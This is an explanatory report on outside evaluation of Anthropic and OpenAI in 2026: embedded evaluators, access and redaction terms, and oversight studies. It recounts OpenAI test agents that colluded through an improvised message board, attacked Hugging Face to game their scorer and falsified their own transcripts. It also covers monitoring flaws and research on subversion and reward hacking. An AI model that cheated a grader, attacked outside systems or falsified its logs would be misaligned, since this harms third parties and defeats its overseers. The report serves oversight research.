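The companies also had influence because METR let them leave the pilot unannounced at any point before they approved the use of their information. A developer could have read an unfavourable private report and withdrawn without the public knowing. METR offered this option partly to protect its working relationships, which also affected what it wrote. It set a high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by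 its conclusions, but readers cannot easily tell from the report which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills found a way to communicate through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

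Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. The first visit lasted two days, as planned. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, and OpenAI invited them back twice. For the last visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

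The larger set let the investigators test for gaps. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From the results, they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts had small pieces missing, so the investigators had a little over 90% of the activity itself. The extra visits also corrected misunderstandings. The investigators had thought a recurring word in the messages was the name of a project phase, but learned on their third visit that it was the name of an agent.

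Three people could not read all this in six days, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, and received well over a thousand pages of analysis. They checked what they could by hand, but the agents' reports were often as hard to follow as the transcripts. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

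Another concern was that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, which could make deceptive behaviour look more innocent. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have. The transcripts were also unreliable, because the agents had experimented with falsifying their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsifications found were small and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out better ones.

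OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The agreement excluded the training history, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. The investigation covered events only through July 13, before the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model. OpenAI had closed off access to that model after the incident, so the investigators could not query it or reproduce its behaviour.

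Mother Jones fairly objected that the result was "not exactly a complete study". METR had estimated that an investigation that also covered the causes could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report to OpenAI, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. OpenAI also suggested changes of emphasis and tone, some of which the investigators accepted. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident, and METR acknowledges that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

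Even so, in those six days the outside investigators produced an account of the agents' motives that did not come solely from OpenAI. OpenAI was still conducting its own investigation and used their work in its report. But they did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

### Researchers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators had closer access in the three-week monitoring tests described earlier, where they used the companies' systems directly. At Anthropic, METR's researcher could use some of the internal monitoring and security systems. An Anthropic employee had proposed this collaboration separately from the Frontier Risk Report. METR published an account of it in March 2026 but held back some findings until the Frontier Risk Report came out in May.

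The exercise at OpenAI ran from July 21 to August 11. CNA reports that the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on October 22, about ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. These terms were stricter than those of the Hugging Face investigation, which took place at OpenAI on some of the same dates. In that investigation, METR could tell readers whether important information was missing.

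Both exercises revealed weaknesses. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed those affecting its deployed safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes when they published.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR could examine data on training and computing power, as well as test results for unreleased models. Four METR researchers, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

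The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's employees had given much higher figures in informal polls, estimating in October that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae notes that METR gave these answers very little weight, because staff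 had put little effort into them and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Readers can examine the benchmark calculation, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this at the top, as the terms allowed, and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check.

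The redactions matter most for the forecast. METR had seen no evidence of a major obstacle that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the project and was not confident. Anthropic removed the analysis behind this judgement, so outside experts cannot check whether METR overlooked, for example, a shortage of data or computing power.

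### What internal access added

The July incident is the clearest case. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so tests of public products would not have covered it. Hugging Face could detect the break-in from its own systems, but the evidence of the agents' reasons was in OpenAI's transcripts. Without those transcripts, an outsider might have assumed that the agents were stealing the test's answers. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

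The important discovery in the pilot review was that Opus 4's training had discouraged it from writing down suspicious thoughts. METR learned this because it could ask Anthropic a question and Anthropic could look up the answer. The model was already publicly available, but testers could have sent it millions of prompts without finding this out.

The acceleration study is a more mixed example. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The results for unreleased models made this argument hard to sustain, but they did not change the estimate much. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 in the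 system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

Access to private documents also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what the company knew. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how much its AI development was accelerating at the time.

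### "Very low" and other words

METR has mostly expressed its conclusions about catastrophic risk in words rather than numbers. In the pilot review, it called the risk from Opus 4 "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed assessment. In the Frontier Risk Report, the key word was "plausibly". Readers can agree with such words while holding very different beliefs about how large the risk is.

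Suppose one reader takes "very low" to mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe per company per year, and another takes it to mean one in a million. If four companies each run this risk for ten years, and the risks are independent across companies and years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, where *p* is the yearly risk per company. That is about 4% for the first reader, which most people would consider intolerable, and about 0.004% for the second.

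Evaluators have a reasonable excuse for not putting a number on the risk. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of this kind, so they have no past rate to calculate from, and a precise figure would imply more knowledge than anyone has. The acceleration study was easier to put into numbers because METR could measure an index. Yet METR's figure of 80% for AI's share of the speed-up was also largely a guess, and METR published it with a warning about its uncertainty. It could do the same for risk by giving a wide range. This would be particularly useful for an assessment that METR intends to repeat, because METR could call a small rogue deployment "plausible" in two successive rounds even if the probability had risen tenfold in between.

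### Evidence the companies chose

All of these projects were voluntary, and the companies controlled most of the evidence. In the pilot review, METR worked from Anthropic's documents and answers. For the Frontier Risk Report, it depended on the companies to report their own incidents. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. A company can mislead an evaluator in this position without lying, by leaving out records that the evaluator does not know exist.

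The evaluators found some ways to depend less on what the companies told them. Tracing randomly chosen messages back to their authors revealed how much of the activity was missing from OpenAI's transcripts. Private interviews could have exposed any false answers on Anthropic's checklist if METR had managed to hold more of them. The embedded researchers could test the monitoring themselves, so they relied less on the company's description of it. None of these methods would reliably uncover a separate project that a company had decided not to mention.

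The companies shared unflattering information. Anthropic corrected its own answer about the chain of thought, and OpenAI supplied more than a thousand transcripts of its agents planning a crime. But Anthropic's correction did not change its main conclusion, and the break-in was already public when OpenAI invited the investigators. Neither company had to decide whether to show an evaluator information that was unknown to outsiders and could have stopped a launch.

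## What did Anthropic and OpenAI grant in the autumn of 2026?

In METR's earlier projects, evaluators mostly asked for evidence and waited to see what the company sent. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access closer to an employee's. Anthropic gave six METR employees this access in October. In November OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations, which started an argument about whether it had kept its promise.

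### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the proposal in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, he was calling on all frontier developers that month to slow down voluntarily. A company that slows down wants to know whether its rivals are doing the same, and Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key step in checking promises to slow down.

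*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the plan, under which every frontier developer would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for the other developers.

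On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a promise matching Amodei's, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. By then, the details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field. Altman promised, in almost the same words as Amodei, to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

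Within two weeks, the companies described rather different arrangements. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on September 18, Anthropic said embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. This access could help them find the company's blind spots. Anthropic added that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see.

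In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to test and seven principles for their work, one of which gave the company time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI also wanted the developer and the assessor to agree on scope and access before testing began, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. An assessor with an agreed scope may need the company's permission to follow up on something odd, while an employee can usually ask around, and much of the later argument concerns this difference.

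Both companies feared that embedded staff would carry secrets to rivals, people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. On October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

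### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced the result on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This could matter more than the hardware, because METR managed only one interview before publication for its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report.

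Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the neural network) remain off limits. Each exclusion has an ordinary justification, but each could hide something relevant to safety. Without customer data, the team may have to rely on Anthropic's account of what went wrong when customers used a model. If a company investigates an incident through its lawyers, the most candid documents might be privileged. Architecture is a trade secret, but it also matters for safety because a new design could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would weaken the monitoring that METR's risk assessments have relied on. METR could partly make up for not seeing the architecture by testing how much a model can do without a chain of thought.

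METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.
- In the third, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. Anthropic is also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

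Starting new evaluators at the lowest level of access makes some sense, because Anthropic has to learn whether it can trust them with secrets. But Anthropic also decides who gets more access, so an evaluator that wants more has a reason to soften any criticism in its first report.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its assessors would be METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor's access depends on its task and may include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with the researchers and engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards while OpenAI is training models and using them internally. OpenAI intends them to complement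 its safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

**Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions, by assessing four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
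3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

The claims support one another. For example, if the fourth is false, a clean record under the third means little, because the monitoring could have missed the attempts. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, records of how staff intervened in training, and behaviour its monitors flagged. This covers much of what Apollo asked developers for in its July essay.

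**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating on the task). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the work will start in early December and last six weeks. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also see selected tests, safety case documents and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models, which outsiders know least about.

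**METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run, read what the model did in training and testing, and use the monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Over the summer, METR also took part in a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring. The two organisations have agreed in principle to a second, broader test but have not settled its scope.

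**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Its researchers will use the company's software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi. It may still be useful, because outside evaluators have had little chance to try such methods on closed models.

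| Company and evaluator | Task | Team or length | Access | Contact with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with three exclusions | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Four claims about subversion | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, intervention and monitoring records | People OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others |
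| OpenAI: Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI: METR | Misaligned behaviour in one training run; monitoring test still under discussion | One run in the first phase | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Apparently none agreed |
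| OpenAI: Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training | Embedded interpretability researchers | Internal models and systems | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce wrote that the access under its own agreement "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work.

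Apollo's terms show the problem with approved contacts. If an engineer who is not on the approved list approaches someone from Apollo about a monitor that has been failing for weeks, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer with a routine technical point may not mind, but one who thinks a manager has ignored the failure would probably say nothing, and evaluators most need to hear from that engineer. Access to Slack messages would have partly made up for this, since Apollo could have seen what staff were worried about without anyone having to come forward.

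OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's scope was smaller than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, and that the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A study of one training run cannot establish whether those incidents form a pattern. Apollo's third claim is broader, but it mainly covers behaviour that OpenAI's monitors had already flagged.

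Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the harshest criticism. All three had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, they think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during Balesni's last week at the company. Balesni asked colleagues why anyone was still negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The published terms support the researchers' main complaint, though they may hold a grudge over being fired.

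thezvi noticed another omission. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, although this came first in Amodei's description of what embedded evaluators were for. OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, argued that the assessors had deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, and that these were chosen because they mattered most for checking safety claims.

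OpenAI has not yet given what Altman promised, and the lack of a standard does little to excuse this. Without one, people can reasonably disagree about whether an "employee-like" evaluator should see the model's architecture, but no standard is needed to know that employees can normally talk to colleagues without clearing each one in advance.

Ahmad's defence is stronger, because narrow access can still be detailed. If the question is whether a particular training run rewarded deception, checkpoints and training records from that run are better evidence than a year of Slack messages. Apollo and METR may learn more about OpenAI's training from these agreements than a generalist with an employee's login would. Broad access is better for finding problems that nobody thought to include in the scope. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, could fill the gaps in OpenAI's first selection of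 transcripts only because OpenAI agreed to extend their work.

OpenAI's remaining argument is that the programme will widen, which should be possible to check within months. Transluce's follow-up is supposed to include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model, which would come closer to auditing the company's conduct. METR's second assessment needs only an agreed scope. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, called METR's first task extremely narrow but thought the agreements were a reasonable first step towards evaluations with better scope and permissions.

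### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Amodei's essay cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. In both cases, outsiders stay long enough to learn how the institution works and see decisions before their consequences appear, neither of which is possible in a two-week visit before a launch.

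METR differs from a bank examiner in its authority. A bank examiner works for a public agency, and the bank cannot choose the examiner or cancel the visit. In September, before Anthropic had announced any terms, Gyges objected that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. That is still true under the terms Anthropic announced in October, which gave up its veto over METR's findings but still require METR to have Anthropic's consent to be in the building.

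METR can publish its findings, whereas American bank examiners must keep most of theirs confidential. But bank examiners can rely on the regulator's legal power to make a bank change, even if the public hears nothing. METR has no power to order changes, so its findings have an effect only if readers or Anthropic's own managers take them seriously.

Another objection is that the METR team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell welcomed the access but pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell expects the METR team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the volume of documents an employee receives, while also trying to design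 its own tests.

METR's study of research acceleration gives a rough idea of what six people can do. Examining that one question took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or some 27 person-weeks. Six people who each work 46 weeks a year have 276 person-weeks, enough for about ten such studies. This estimate is generous, because Anthropic's own staff collected much of the data for the acceleration study, and the six will also have to deal with unplanned incidents. But examining ten well-chosen questions a year would be far more outside scrutiny than any frontier developer has had.

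Six people can't read everything, and auditors rarely do, but the team can draw records at random. Concealing something is risky if employees don't know which records the team will pick. Sampling works less well for rare events, such as a single serious episode among millions of agent runs. The METR team can also use AI agents to read more, although in the Hugging Face investigation such agents overlooked data and invented findings. Krell's proposed test is whether Anthropic increases the number of embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

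### METR's acceleration assessment

On November 5, three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, METR published its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had begun the study on August 12, a month before the pledges, and worked under different terms from those announced in October. METR writes that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the October terms allow only narrowly defined redactions. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. METR's October 20 review of Anthropic's report on misalignment was conducted under even older terms. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, and Jurkovic and colleagues warn that they did not have the access described in the announcement.

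What METR did have was a large amount of data that Anthropic collected for it. thezvi reproduces METR's summary of the evidence, which included:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts agents spent on them;
- the history of improvements in training methods, and figures for training compute;
- headcount, and how much progress Anthropic credited to particular people;
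- code output, and spending on AI agents over time;
- internal surveys, and documents on research that AI had done on its own.

The interviews covered a wide range of topics agreed in advance but left out the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. Two of its researchers met METR frequently and spent substantial time gathering and analysing data. METR could hardly have managed without this work, but it meant that the people being examined helped prepare the evidence.

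Anthropic had invited METR to check its August statement that it did not believe its models had reached a threshold the company had set itself. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this threshold as the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

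In May, METR had reviewed an earlier argument by Anthropic about automated research. That argument relied on much weaker evidence, a survey of how staff used Anthropic's model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. It advised Anthropic to report evidence that would give earlier warning, and in the autumn it could examine such evidence itself.

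METR's estimate that progress had become 1.9 times as fast is almost exactly at the threshold. Its confidence interval extends well to either side, so the estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI would then account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase (0.8 × 0.9), and would alone have raised the rate to about 1.7. If the threshold counts only AI's contribution, Anthropic would be somewhat further from it, though still within the margin of error.

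The evidence about how Anthropic's staff work is harder to interpret. Staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain, which The Indian Express says is double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If they exaggerate by about the same factor each time, the doubling is informative even though the 12-fold figure is not. METR was told that most of the gain came from AI assisting human researchers, and it saw some signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

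In its companion review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read the report and Anthropic's safety policy, thought by November that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic's stronger security and monitoring are due when it reaches the threshold, but its August statement implied that it still had time.

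Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which ran to about 100 pages. Even the full evidence might not settle it. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to put it together. The study is good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before on tasks with clear answers, but Lorica notes that the findings may not apply to messier work.

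### Google, Meta and xAI

Amodei wanted every frontier developer to embed evaluators. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, UA.News reports, but a company can fulfil a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator without embedding one. Google and Meta shared sensitive material for a limited exercise, METR's company-wide assessment in early 2026. xAI has given METR access and tokens (free use of its models), according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. These contributions help evaluators test models but do not let them follow a company's decisions from the inside for months, as METR's team at Anthropic now can.

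## Who decides what is published?

The contract between an evaluator and a developer determines which findings the evaluator may publish, what the company can remove, and whether readers will find out that something is missing. These terms vary widely, and METR worked under at least four versions of them in 2026.

### From written approval to full freedom

The most restrictive terms require an evaluator to get the company's written approval before publishing anything, as in the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025. Under those terms, evaluators may use their results for non-commercial research if they reveal no confidential information and OpenAI approves the text first. Confidential information includes the evaluator's own results and the terms of the contract, so an evaluator who followed the contract strictly could not complain publicly that OpenAI had blocked a report.

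The definition also covers the output of any version of a model that the public cannot use on the day of publication. Once OpenAI releases a model, this clause no longer applies to tests of the released version, but it still applies to tests of earlier checkpoints, which OpenAI usually does not release. Another excerpt ends confidentiality for most information after two years, though trade secrets stay protected.

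As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI has used its power sparingly. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had redacted from its GPT-5 report: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and thought such a review reasonable for a report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

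OpenAI asked for one material change to METR's gpt-oss review. METR (2025) had compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had followed up on a recommendation about its danger thresholds. OpenAI considers unreleased drafts confidential, so METR deleted the comparison. The edit was small, but it removed some evidence of whether the review had changed anything. Readers know about the deletion only because METR was free to mention it. An evaluator bound by the excerpted contract would have needed OpenAI's approval to do so.

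A company may keep the full report private and publish only a summary. Readers then get the main conclusions but cannot check the reasoning behind them. System cards contain many summaries of outside tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards.

Readers are worse off if the company can also cut material from the summary and the evaluator cannot reveal the cuts. METR and Redwood Research accepted both restrictions when they tested OpenAI's monitoring. One flaw they found could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Readers cannot tell whether this was the worst flaw in the private report. The evaluators did at least disclose the restriction,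 and they said they expected more transparency in future.

For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could tell readers about important gaps. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused every wording that hinted at it, METR would have had to change that statement, and readers would have known that something was missing. Curly brackets mark the passages of agents' reasoning that METR paraphrased because it could not quote them.

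Under its October terms for METR, Anthropic can redact information only if it falls into narrow categories defined in advance. CNA gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may describe the redactions and say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. Anthropic can still insist on a redaction that METR considers unjustified.

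In March 2026, for example, METR reviewed each of the five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR pointed out that one of these contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. The fifth was labelled as protecting public safety, and METR would have added "operational security". METR thought that disclosing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about part of one passage. The labels matter when a contract allows redaction only in listed categories, because a company then has a reason to label commercially sensitive material as something else if commercial sensitivity is not on the list.

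At present, evaluators' freedom to publish everything they learn mostly applies to tests of released products, for which OpenAI requires no approval. None of the terms that METR, Apollo or Transluce have described extends this freedom to non-public information, so the evaluators with the most freedom to publish tend to have the least access.

Practice also varies between developers. In a November 2025 comparison based partly on companies' survey answers, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI let evaluators publish after a review and possible redaction, while Z.ai, a Chinese developer, let them publish without approval once the model was released. It also found that Google DeepMind did not name its outside testers, and that the company's own staff rated the results and wrote the reports.

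### What Apollo hears from OpenAI's staff

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. According to the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

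Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was down for a whole weekend. Apollo can look for a gap in the monitoring records. If it finds one, it does not need an attestation, though OpenAI could still ask it to remove confidential details. If Apollo has no records for that weekend, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI does, Apollo can publish the fact as confirmed by the company, which is better evidence than an anonymous remark. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined an attestation and that this weakens Apollo's conclusion about detecting subversion, but readers would not learn about the weekend.

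The rule has some merit. Employees misremember things and repeat rumours, so an evaluator who publishes what they say will get some facts wrong. A company also risks embarrassment if its public attestation proves false. But METR (2025) could not publish the answers on Anthropic's assurance checklist, so outsiders could not catch a false answer.

The weakness is that Apollo's readers would not know why OpenAI had refused. OpenAI might decline because the engineer was wrong, because nobody can check, or because the story is true and embarrassing. Readers would learn more if OpenAI had to choose between "true", "false" and "we will not say".

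Asking for an attestation also tells OpenAI that somebody has talked. Apollo can speak freely only with approved staff, so a manager could often guess who it was. thezvi notes that the three safety researchers OpenAI recently fired had ostensibly shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, and thinks the firings, justified or not, could discourage others from talking. OpenAI told NPR that assessors have a process for getting statements from the company about things they learn informally. That is true, but the process begins by alerting the employer, so it will not reassure a nervous employee.

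### The October negotiations

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication.

Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models operate and the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

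Anthropic's reply fits the three tiers it announced on October 15. OpenAI's reply is harder to reconcile with its record. Eleven months earlier, it had released contract excerpts that required its written approval for any publication. Later in October, METR and Redwood published the summary of their monitoring test, but they could not independently disclose its redactions. OpenAI's practice may have improved since then. Under the November agreement, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence that supports a conclusion.

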